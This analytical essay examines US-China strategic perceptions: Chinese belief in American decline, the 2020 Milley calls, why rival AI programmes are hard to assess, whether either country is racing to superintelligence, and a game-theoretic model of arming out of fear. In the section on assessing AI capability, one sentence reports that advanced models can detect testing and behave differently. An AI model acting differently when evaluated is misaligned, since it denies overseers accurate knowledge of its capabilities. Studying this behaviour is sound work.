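Czin and Matthias searched a large Chinese database and found that the slogan had become much less common in academic journals since 2021, though it was still more common than before Donald Trump's first election. In newspapers, its use rose sharply again in the year before they published. Infobae's *China ve al EE. UU. de Trump como un imperio en decadencia* (2026), citing Brookings research, reported that official Chinese sources had used terms for American decline nearly twice as often in 2025. The article also described a January 2026 report by a nationalist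 think tank linked to Renmin University in Beijing, whose title thanked Trump. The report argued that his tariffs and attacks on allies had weakened the United States, and that his hostility had united China and pushed it towards self-reliance.

Chinese commentators can interpret almost any American action as a sign of decline. When the Biden administration strengthened alliances, state media called it "hegemonic anxiety". When the Trump administration abandoned that approach, they took that as a sign of decline too. Czin and Matthias compare this to a doctor who gives every patient the same diagnosis, whatever the symptoms. They trace it partly to Lenin's teaching that capitalist powers inevitably decay and become more violent as they do, so even American resistance can count as evidence of decline. The claim also makes the party's own system look better at home.

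However, the Chinese belief in American decline may be partly right, even if it is convenient. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has described the period of unrivalled American power as "an anomaly" that was bound to end. In a poll by the Carnegie Endowment, most respondents thought that the United States was declining in relative power, and nearly two thirds thought that China already matched or exceeded it in global influence. The American share of world power can fall while the country remains rich, inventive and heavily armed. Chinese officials may be right to expect that share to keep shrinking, but there is much less evidence that the American system is collapsing, as Chinese state media suggest.

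Chinese scholars and officials disagree about whether the United States is in decline and whether China would benefit. Zha (2014), in *Is a Declining U.S. Good for China?*, asked which country would gain from American decline and answered "certainly not China." He recalled that people had also predicted American decline after the 1973 oil embargo and in the 1980s, when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States. Wang Jisi of Peking University has written that American decline continues but so does American resilience, and he treats the sense of decline as more a mood than a matter of statistics. By contrast, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in December 2025 of economic decline and social fragmentation in countries that seek hegemony. *American Power* (Wu, 2026) describes a renewed debate over whether the decay of American hegemony is irreversible.

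Around 2021, some analysts predicted that China's belief in American decline would make it more confrontational. Czin and Matthias found no close link between that belief and confrontational behavior. Chinese officials concluded that time was on their side and that a declining America could still do great damage, so provoking it made no sense. In 2023 Wang Fan, the dean of China Foreign Affairs University, wrote that a declining America could only concentrate on suppressing its challengers. In 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would not gamble on the United States losing. Brands and Beckley make an argument about China that closely resembles Wang's about America, but the belief that the other country was declining led to caution in Beijing and to calls for urgency in Washington. One reason may be that Brands and Beckley expected the danger to come in the next few years,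 while Chinese officials expected their own position to improve if they avoided a fight.

That caution has weakened. In autumn 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists, and Xi responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many American industries need. Czin and Matthias interpret this as a shift from defence to offence, noting that the party's plan for the next five years tells officials to seize the initiative. They also cite a December 2025 broadcast with Wu and another scholar. Its title urged China to make good use of an opening in American politics in 2026, as one would expect from people who think their rival is weak.

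American politicians have also noticed the slogan. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump posted that Xi had "very elegantly" described the United States as perhaps a declining nation. Trump agreed that this had been true under Biden but said it no longer was. According to Republic World's *'Sleepy Joe': Trump Reframes Xi’s ‘Declining Nation’ Remark As Jab at Biden*, it was unclear whether Xi had repeated the idea in the closed meetings.

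### Whether feeling stronger makes people more hawkish

In five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, Caleb Pomeroy, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, found that people who felt their own state was stronger than others held more hawkish views, for example about threats in the South China Sea. This feeling predicted their views better than personality or moral values did. In a later exchange with other scholars, *The Sense of Power and Foreign Policy Hawkishness* (2024), he added that a sense of weakness goes with dovishness. People who believe the rival is declining will usually feel that their own country is stronger, so his findings suggest that they will also tend to be more hawkish.

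*The Psychology of Power*, a working paper by Pomeroy (2021), explains the likely mechanism. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful become more confident, pay more attention to opportunities and rely more on gut feeling and stereotypes. People who feel weak pay closer attention to others because others control what happens to them. A government that feels strong may therefore rely more on the image it already has of its rival.

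In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2024) found that in each group he studied, people who felt stronger felt less safe.

| Participants | What differed between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 880 adults in Beijing, 2021 | Their imaginary country was much stronger than a neighbour building nuclear weapons, or about as strong | The stronger group saw a greater threat and was readier to attack the neighbour's nuclear sites |
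| 1,434 adults in the US, 2024 | Their imaginary country was much stronger, about as strong or much weaker | The strongest group was most likely to think the neighbour aggressive and to favour an attack |
| 245 members of Russia's elite, 2020 | How far they thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown | Those who saw more growth felt more threatened by the United States, NATO and Ukraine |
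| A further sample of US adults | Whether they read that American power had risen or fallen over ten years | Those who read that it had risen were more likely to say that the country faced many threats |

In both nuclear experiments, every participant read that the neighbour had a 10 percent chance of eventually using its weapons against them, so the danger was the same for everyone. The effect on perceived threat was small, roughly a quarter of a point on the scales Pomeroy used. In the American experiment, the effect on support for an attack was larger, 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, but it is harder to interpret. The strong group also read that an attack would have a 90 percent chance of success, while the weak group read 5 percent, so some participants probably favoured attacking simply because it would work.

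Among Pomeroy's Chinese respondents, those who already thought other countries were hostile reacted most strongly to feeling powerful. Believing that the other country is both hostile and in decline may therefore be more dangerous than believing only one of these.

These findings count against Brands and Beckley, because they suggest that people in rising countries feel more threatened than people in declining ones. China's recent behaviour fits the findings fairly well. It was restrained while its officials thought the United States was weakening but still stronger, and more assertive once they felt confident. But China is a single case, and most of Pomeroy's participants were ordinary people with nothing at stake. A leader who expects to permanently lose power, influence or a territorial claim may behave differently from a survey respondent who reads that the country is weaker. The findings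 also don't cover the situation Pomeroy considers most worrying, in which both countries believe they have the advantage.

### The autumn of 2020

In late 2020, American intelligence agencies found signs that Beijing feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American military officer, described what followed in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021). *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, his memorandum for Congress, gives a dated list of events.

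Relations had worsened all summer. In July Washington hardened its position on the South China Sea and closed China's consulate in Houston, and Beijing closed the American consulate in Chengdu. In August the US health secretary visited Taiwan, and several Chinese scholars expressed alarm that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict to win the November election. By mid-September PLA officials were claiming that China's leaders feared such a plot, and later that month state media speculated about an "October Surprise". In mid-October the PLA accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. Foreign media claimed on 21 October that all five of the PLA's regional commands were on high alert.

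The fear resembled the second kind of reasoning about decline, in which a leader in trouble at home attacks because he is running out of time. But it concerned one president's election more than the fate of the United States, and American moves that summer had given Chinese officials good reason to think Washington was hostile.

On 22 October Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. On 29 October a PLA spokesperson acknowledged the rumours and said Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a military crisis. Milley spoke to Li the next day with eight people sitting in. He testified that his message was to stay calm and de-escalate, and that he told the Chinese, "We are not going to attack you." He said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack.

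The reassurance didn't last. On 9 November Trump dismissed Esper, whose assurance the PLA had quoted eleven days earlier. In December the PLA refused to attend a regular meeting on safety at sea, and on 31 December it asked for another call with Milley. The request came before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which people often connect with the second call. The two generals spoke on 8 January, with eleven people attending on the American side. Milley testified that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted both calls. Each call took eight days to arrange, counting from Esper's order for the first and the PLA's request for the second. That would be far too slow if a crisis developed within hours.

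The dispute in Washington concerned Milley's conduct more than China's fears. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* reported that the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, in their book *Peril*, called the conversations secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China if he were ordered to attack. Then-Senator Marco Rubio urged President Biden to fire Milley and accused him of contemplating a "treasonous leak", according to Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials*. Milley replied that he had coordinated both calls with the staffs of Esper and Esper's successor, and he told a House committee that he would not tip off any enemy. The record of coordination contradicts the claim of secrecy, at least within the government. It doesn't settle what he said to Li about a warning, since the public has only the conflicting accounts from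 Milley and the book.

It is also unclear how serious the Chinese fear was. The intelligence behind the calls remains unpublished, and the PLA had reason to exaggerate its alarm if it wanted American ships and aircraft to stay further away. Its request for a second call suggests that at least some of the fear was real. By 30 January 2021, Chinese forces were reportedly lowering their readiness, possibly because of Milley's calls. But Trump had left office ten days earlier, which alone would have ended a fear that he was about to start a war to stay in power.

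## Why AI programmes are hard to read, and whether both countries are racing

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese and American officials worried about ships, aircraft and alert levels, which each side could at least partly observe. A government judging its rival's AI programme has far less to observe. Much of the evidence fits both peaceful and threatening explanations, so officials rely more on their existing image of the rival.

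### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies and asked why governments had managed to limit some by treaty but not others. They rated each technology on how easily its military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

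| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What states could agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range ballistic missiles | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that they could verify in several ways |
| Nuclear material and plants | Hardly | Narrowly | Intensive inspections |
| Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | Yes | Widely | Limits that they checked with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections |
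| Cyber weapons, most drones and space weapons | Hardly | Widely | Almost nothing |

In the 1970s an analyst could easily tell a military missile from a civilian rocket. American and Soviet civilian rockets burned liquid fuel and stood above ground at launch centres, while the missiles sat in silos at isolated sites. Large guns and heavy armour made battleships just as easy to recognise, so the great naval powers were able to limit them by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspections.

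The purpose of a nuclear plant can be hard to judge, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments dealt with this by sending inspectors. They could accept inspections because a visit to a reactor revealed little about their other military forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb.

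Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to lack both advantages. Any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in a system's code, so an inspector would have to see its inner workings. Because so many other military and commercial systems will contain AI, inspecting one could expose many more. They are extrapolating from older technologies, and AI may prove easier to check than they think. But even without a treaty, a government faces much the same difficulty when it tries to work out what a rival is building.

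How easily outsiders can tell a military technology from a civilian one can be judged by its physical form, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly it could be converted. AI is hard to distinguish on all four measures. From outside, a data centre running a chatbot looks like one running a war game. Developers train commercial and military models by similar methods, soldiers can use a model over an ordinary network, and adapting a civilian model may take much less time than converting a shipyard.

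*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examined how hard it is to tell civilian from military AI at each stage of building a system. Hickey, an analyst at OpenAI, argued that a computer cluster for climate modelling could also simulate a war, and that a developer could turn a customer-service model into one that analyses intelligence. He thought computing power was easier to assess than data or algorithms. He also thought the models that make civilian and military activity hard to tell apart might help, because they could sift through far more information about a rival than human analysts can. He left open which effect would be larger.

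Even observers who knew that a system was military would struggle to judge how capable it was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. Analysts rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a model can do well because its developers trained it on similar questions, and its score can change with the software around it. Advanced models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore both enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

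Deployment is also hidden. A long-range missile needs a launcher, a crew and test flights, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. An army can download a public model and run it on its own servers without the developer knowing. Companies also keep their strongest models private while they test them. Xiao (2026), writing from Beijing in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, says that AI is so opaque and changes so quickly that neither government can easily verify the other's intentions, and each comes to fear a strategic miscalculation.

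### Why the same technology frightens Washington in one country and not in another

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Brian Kot's 2025 Oxford thesis, argues that distinguishability depends on the country that holds a technology as well as on the technology itself. Kot's example is Taiwan, which has long dominated the production of advanced chips but which Washington does not see as a threat. He identifies two features of a country that make its civilian technology look more threatening.

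A government's power over private business can make its country's AI programme hard to read. If the state can place its own people on a company's board, hold shares that carry a veto or require the company by law to support state goals, foreigners will doubt that the company could refuse to help the army. Civil-military integration, the degree to which civilian and defence industries share technology, factories and staff, can have the same effect. Where armed forces regularly buy from commercial firms, a foreign government will expect civilian advances to end up in weapons.

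China's government has much more power over business than the American government does, but Kot cites research which found that the American system for turning technology into military strength is larger and more mature than China's, and mixes public and private institutions more thoroughly. The Pentagon has a Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology, and American AI companies that once refused defence work have increasingly accepted it. A Chinese analyst who looked only at civil-military integration would therefore have good reason to treat an American laboratory's civilian model as a potential military one, though an American official could fairly reply that the laboratory is free to refuse defence work.

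When distrust is high enough, the distinction between civilian and military goods can disappear. The Declaration of London of 1909 tried to sort wartime cargo into goods used only for war, goods with both military and civilian uses, and goods unlikely to be used for war. Governments abandoned the scheme as soon as the First World War began, because any trade freed resources for the enemy's army.

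This raises a problem for Kot's argument, because suspicion may come first. An official who already believes that China is hostile will probably find its companies hard to tell from its army, whatever their actual ties. Kot measures American fear by how far Washington tightened its export controls, but Washington could also have tightened them because AI had become more valuable. He considers whether the link he found might be spurious and warns that a single case cannot establish the theory. He studied only how Americans see China, mostly through English-language sources. His argument still explains why American officials stopped trying to separate good Chinese customers from bad ones and restricted the whole country.

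### Military-civil fusion

American officials most often support that suspicion by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of breaking down the barriers between its civilian economy and its defence industry. Vice President Mike Pence, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and other officials in the first Trump administration cited the policy in speeches and used it to justify a broad range of measures, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

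Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who wrote that report, called the administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic" in Defense One (2021), a defence news site. They gave the example of TikTok, the Chinese video platform, which the administration tried to ban partly for being an "active" participant in fusion, despite scant evidence that it had harmed national security. The policy was also older than officials implied. Deng Xiaoping launched a predecessor in 1978, directing military factories to make civilian goods, and Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, before Xi Jinping took power.

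Kania and Laskai acknowledged the danger of military-civil fusion, writing that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive foreign technology and quietly passed it to the military. Two years later, Kania told a US commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to catch up with the United States and ultimately surpass it. One can think that fusion matters and also that officials described it badly.

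In *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Farrow, an American air force captain, argues for the strong version of the official view, that fusion lets China turn civilian technology into military power quickly and efficiently. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a later study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers evidence on this claim from 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more.

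Of the 15 most successful suppliers, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. But nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, two thirds of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Their websites often advertised products for both civilian and military customers.

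These findings support an important part of the official view. The PLA does buy AI from ostensibly private firms, and an American company that sells to such a firm may be helping the PLA without knowing it. Defense One (2025) describes one of these firms, JOUAV, which markets drones and software that combines data from thermal sensors. A fishing crew without military training could use them to spot ships at night beyond the horizon, and a distant observer couldn't tell that the boat was serving as a military lookout.

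The same findings give much less support to the claim that the conversion is quick and efficient. The 2,090 notices that stated a value came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*, Beijing's promise to let private firms bid for defence work was mostly talk for decades. The government began to push harder in 2016, but bureaucracy and corruption still get in the way. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the growth in private suppliers at all.

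Their data have gaps that could change the picture in either direction. They saw no classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones, so the PLA must spend more on AI than their data show. They also relied on what companies disclosed about their own ownership, and they think many suppliers that look private almost certainly have indirect or concealed ties to the state. An official who believes that every Chinese company serves the army could treat the missing information as proof. The notices don't rule this out, but they are also no evidence that it is true of the many Chinese AI companies that never appear in them.

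This uncertainty pushes policy towards broad measures. The United States has sanctioned very few of the private suppliers and research institutions in the data, and finding the rest one at a time is slow. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Sam Bresnick said that Washington was moving towards a "sledgehammer approach" because it is easy. Broad measures also hurt Chinese companies that have never dealt with the PLA, and Chinese officials take this as confirmation that the United States objects to China's development as a whole. They may also find American complaints about military-civil fusion hypocritical, because Chinese planners have treated the American defence industry as a model as well as a threat since the late 1990s.

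### The DeepSeek shock

Americans overestimated how easily China could turn civilian AI into weapons, but many also underestimated how good its civilian AI was. After Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, one analyst quoted by Kot said Chinese companies were "basically going back to the Stone Age".

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1. It worked through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

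The alarm included a new mistake about DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many people compared this with the whole budgets of American laboratories and concluded that China could now build advanced AI for almost nothing. The comparison made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was, because the figure counted only the cost of renting the chips for that run and left out earlier research and experiments.

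DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost in late December, and an article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) was already describing a DeepSeek "breakthrough" on 29 December. China's capabilities changed very little between then and the market panic four weeks later, but more Americans were paying attention. Some of them attributed the model to smuggled chips or copying from American systems. These suspicions were not baseless, but people who thought China incapable of innovation had a strong reason to prefer such explanations before anyone had checked them.

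The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites this figure, which comes from a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It is too old to show how far apart the two countries are in late 2026.

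Analysts now usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI either by comparing the scores of each country's best model on the same tests, or by counting the months before a Chinese model reaches a score that an American model reached earlier. The two methods can give different impressions. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a weaker model looks almost as good as a stronger one, and a delay of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. Both methods cover only models that outsiders can try, and neither measures how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run or how well its army uses them.

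A narrow gap between competitors may be more dangerous than a wide one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. One of them, a mathematical model of technology races, suggested that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, since each side can hope to lead and fear being overtaken. If the United States and China both misjudge a small gap, each could believe it is about to fall behind.

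### Are both governments racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans took DeepSeek as proof that the two countries were in a race. China clearly competes hard in AI, but saying that it is racing to superintelligence is a much stronger claim. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and a government racing towards it would be trying to get there first because it thought the winner could permanently dominate the other country. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which makes American statements harder to interpret.

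The evidence on whether the United States is racing begins with official statements. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It would aim to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump was still insisting that whoever wins AI wins. Companies use the same language. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the government in March 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

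US actions have been less consistent than US rhetoric. The commission only makes recommendations, and Congress has not created the programme it proposed. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose was to use AI for scientific research. His administration also repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. The most intense American race is arguably between private companies.

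Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. They add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and it resembles earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign danger. The companies' interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false.

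Rendall and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than Ó hÉigeartaigh. They find neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they observe that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add the qualification "at any rate in public", which matters because a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. However, a programme large enough to overtake the United States would need enormous amounts of chips and electricity, which would be hard to hide completely. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which would be odd if their government expected those models to bring it lasting dominance. But a country that is behind might still do this to win users and weaken the leader.

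The best evidence on the other side is what Chinese companies say. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal and set out the stages by which he expected to reach it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that his company's aim is AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report with a headline about China "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Given such statements, "almost entirely" is too strong. Abiri also finds that officials and companies in both countries use the idea of a race, although most of those he quotes at the start of his article are American.

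Chinese and American companies both say they aim to build superintelligence, but few people would accept OpenAI's ambitions as proof of what the White House wants. China's government has more power over its companies, so it could more easily make their goal its own. Until it directs them to pursue superintelligence, their statements are mainly evidence of what their founders believe and what those founders think will attract investors and staff.

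The Chinese state's plans point to competition with the United States but contain much less about superintelligence. In its proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. It also called for spreading AI through industry, science and public services under its "AI Plus" policy. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition would probably put less effort into bringing today's AI into factories. Chinese-made chips would help China in a race, but a country that had lost access to foreign chips would want to make its own even if it were not racing.

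State funding is also hard to interpret. A government-backed chip-making fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and in January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). A month later, Alibaba alone promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI. The state's contribution is substantial, but it looks more like support for an industry than a national project with a single goal.

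China still takes military AI seriously. McFaul and colleagues write that Beijing considers AI essential to matching and surpassing American forces. Later CSET research, described in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, found the PLA testing AI for tracking ships, finding targets and operating unmanned vehicles. According to Hatz, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses. The public evidence that China is competing in military AI is much stronger than the evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, so Americans who treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second will overestimate the danger.

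### How a false belief in a race could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. Suppose officials in Washington become convinced that Beijing has a secret plan to build superintelligence first. They fund a large programme, deny China more technology and drop safety rules that might slow the work. Chinese officials read American documents about winning and dominance and conclude that the United States wants a permanent lead. They merge their leading laboratories, stop publishing models and put the work under military secrecy. American intelligence agencies notice the secrecy, and Washington takes it as proof of the secret plan.

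Chinese leaders who expect the United States to decline could also lose their patience if they came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage. An American campaign to persuade the world that everything depends on coming first could therefore convince these leaders, the people Washington least wants to convince. Xiao writes that American calls to win the race have already turned AI from a question of efficiency and innovation into one of national power.

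American officials may feel that wrongly assuming a race would only waste money and damage relations, while wrongly dismissing one could lose them everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, because the United States could slow down without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues reply that this leaves out many of the risks of racing. The United States might lose, the rivalry might lead to war, or either country might build a system that nobody can control. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, or that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

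Abiri argues that each government can cite the other as a reason to remove safeguards, which leaves both exposed to the same accidents and misuse. This can happen even if neither government wants superintelligence, as long as each believes the other will not slow down. Companies that dislike regulation have an incentive to encourage that belief.

Once both countries were racing, their behaviour would look the same whether the original belief that the other was racing had been correct or had caused the race. The order of events would be the best clue. DeepSeek's ambition to build AGI is older than the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, so American policy did not create it. Alibaba's announcement came two months after the AI Action Plan, but it followed years of similar promises from American companies, which Wu could have been copying. The Chinese government has not publicly announced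 a programme to reach superintelligence first. If it does, analysts will need to know what Washington did in the months before.

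## When fear alone is enough to make a country arm

A country may arm against a rival that it believes is probably peaceful. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in his work on trust between states, which defines trust as the probability one state assigns to the other being a security seeker. A simplified version of his model lets us calculate how much trust a government needs before it can safely hold back from arming. It also shows how a government that underestimates its rival's fear can lose that trust too quickly.

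### How much trust restraint requires

Two states each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A security seeker does best when neither arms (3 points). If it arms while the other holds back, it is safe but has wasted money and soured relations (2 points). If both arm, it pays for a race and ends up no safer (1 point). Its worst outcome is to hold back while the other arms (0 points). A greedy state would rather arm alone than see both hold back. These numbers are illustrative, but Yoder and Haynes rank the outcomes the same way in their account of Kydd's model.

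| | The rival holds back | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A security seeker holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A security seeker arms** | 2 | 1 |
| **A greedy state holds back** | 2 | 0 |
| **A greedy state arms** | 3 | 1 |

A greedy state always arms, because arming leaves it one point better off whatever the rival does. A security seeker's choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back brings 3 points if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Arming brings 2 points if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival arms, so it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as arming when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 0.5.

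For people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage, being caught unarmed is far worse than 0. If it is worth −2, the average value of holding back falls to 5*p* − 2, and holding back now makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.75. A government could therefore arm even if it thought there was a two-in-three chance that its rival would hold back.

The bar depends on how much a country loses by being caught unarmed compared with how much it loses by arming needlessly. Arming needlessly always loses it 1 point (2 instead of 3). Being caught unarmed loses it 1 point in the original version (0 instead of 1) and 3 points in the version with −2. The bar is the loss from being caught unarmed divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 1/2 in the original version and 3/4 in the other. If being caught unarmed were worth −8, the bar would be 0.9, and a security seeker would arm against almost any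 country.

Fear of the race itself lowers the bar for holding back. If officials think that racing would push both countries into building unsafe systems, they might value a race at 0.5 instead of 1, and the bar would fall to a third. If they think a race would be as bad as being caught unarmed, they have no reason to arm out of fear. But a rival racing alone might also build a system that nobody could control, and holding back would not protect a country from that. Much of the disagreement about racing between people like Aschenbrenner and those like Rendall and colleagues is about how bad these outcomes would be, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about China's intentions.

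Even a security seeker may arm out of fear. Suppose two security seekers will each hold back only if they are at least 75 percent sure that the other will too, and each sees a 60 percent chance that the other is a security seeker. Neither can be sure enough to hold back, so both arm, although each thinks the other is probably peaceful and neither has made a mistake.

### How an observer misreads a frightened rival

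Suppose two officials in the same government both think there is a 60 percent chance that a rival is a security seeker, and then they see it arm. They disagree only about how often a security seeker in the rival's position would arm out of fear. One thinks it would do so 80 percent of the time, and the other thinks 20 percent. Both know that a greedy state always arms. The table shows what each official should conclude if we imagine 100 possible rivals, 60 of them security seekers.

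| | Official who allows for fear | Official who overlooks fear |
|---|---|---|
| Security seekers that arm | 48 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Greedy states that arm | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Chance that a rival that has armed is a security seeker | 48 of 88, about 0.55 | 12 of 52, about 0.23 |

The official who overlooks fear will now want to arm even if the bar is only 0.5. This official puts the chance that the rival is a security seeker at 0.23. Greedy states never hold back, so even if every security seeker were guaranteed to hold back from now on, the official would put the chance that the rival holds back at only 0.23.

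The official who allows for fear still puts the chance that the rival is a security seeker at 0.55. Even so, holding back would make sense only if a security seeker were about 92 percent certain to hold back from now on. If frightened states continue to arm 80 percent of the time, the chance that the rival holds back is only about 0.11, and this official should arm too. Knowing that a rival may be frightened therefore doesn't make it safe to hold back, but it does affect what else seems worth trying. An offer that might calm the rival looks sensible to this official, but would look like appeasement to one who put the chance at 0.23.

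Officials are likely to overlook fear as a motive for a rival's arming because, as Jervis explained, they assume the rival knows that they mean no harm. By the logic of Acheson's remark about NATO, only a guilty country would feel threatened, so any arming would prove that the rival was greedy.

But the official who assumes 20 percent could be right. If security seekers arm that rarely, 0.23 is the correct belief, and the official who assumes 80 percent trusts the rival too much. British leaders in the 1930s made this kind of mistake about Germany. Nobody can observe the true percentage, but it should be higher where security seekers have more reason to be afraid. Most people in the CISS survey thought the United States was trying to contain China's rise. If Chinese leaders think so too, even a China that wanted only security would be quite likely to arm.

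The level of trust a security seeker needs to refrain from arming should also be higher if both countries believe that AI will be decisive. If that level is 0.75 and trust is only 0.6, every security seeker arms, just as a hostile state would. Seeing the rival arm therefore doesn't help an observer tell which kind of state it is, and the observer should still put the probability that the rival is a security seeker at 0.6. Some Americans argue both that no responsible country could risk falling behind in AI and that China's efforts to keep up reveal its hostile aims. If Chinese leaders accept the first claim, their efforts are poor evidence of hostile aims.

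With AI, an observer may not know whether the rival has armed. Suppose the official who overlooks fear also knows that half of the security seekers that hold back have civilian AI programmes that look military from outside. Of the 60 security seekers, 12 arm and 24 more appear to, so 36 of the 76 rivals that seem to be arming are security seekers. The official's belief that the rival is a security seeker should fall only to 0.47. An official who forgets how ambiguous AI programmes are will become too suspicious, even if they judge the rival's fear correctly.

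Mistakes can also build up when a rival makes several moves. If the official who overlooks fear treats a second military programme as entirely new evidence, the belief falls from 0.23 to about 0.06. Even for the official who allows for fear, treating it this way would lower the belief to 0.49. But a state frightened enough to start one programme is probably frightened enough to start another, so the second programme should change an observer's mind much less than the first.

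### What the model leaves out

The model has only two kinds of state, but a real state can be greedy about some things and frightened about others, as Jackson argued about China and Taiwan. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In the United States, however, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, so a Chinese observer could easily mistake a company's commercial plan for a government decision to arm.

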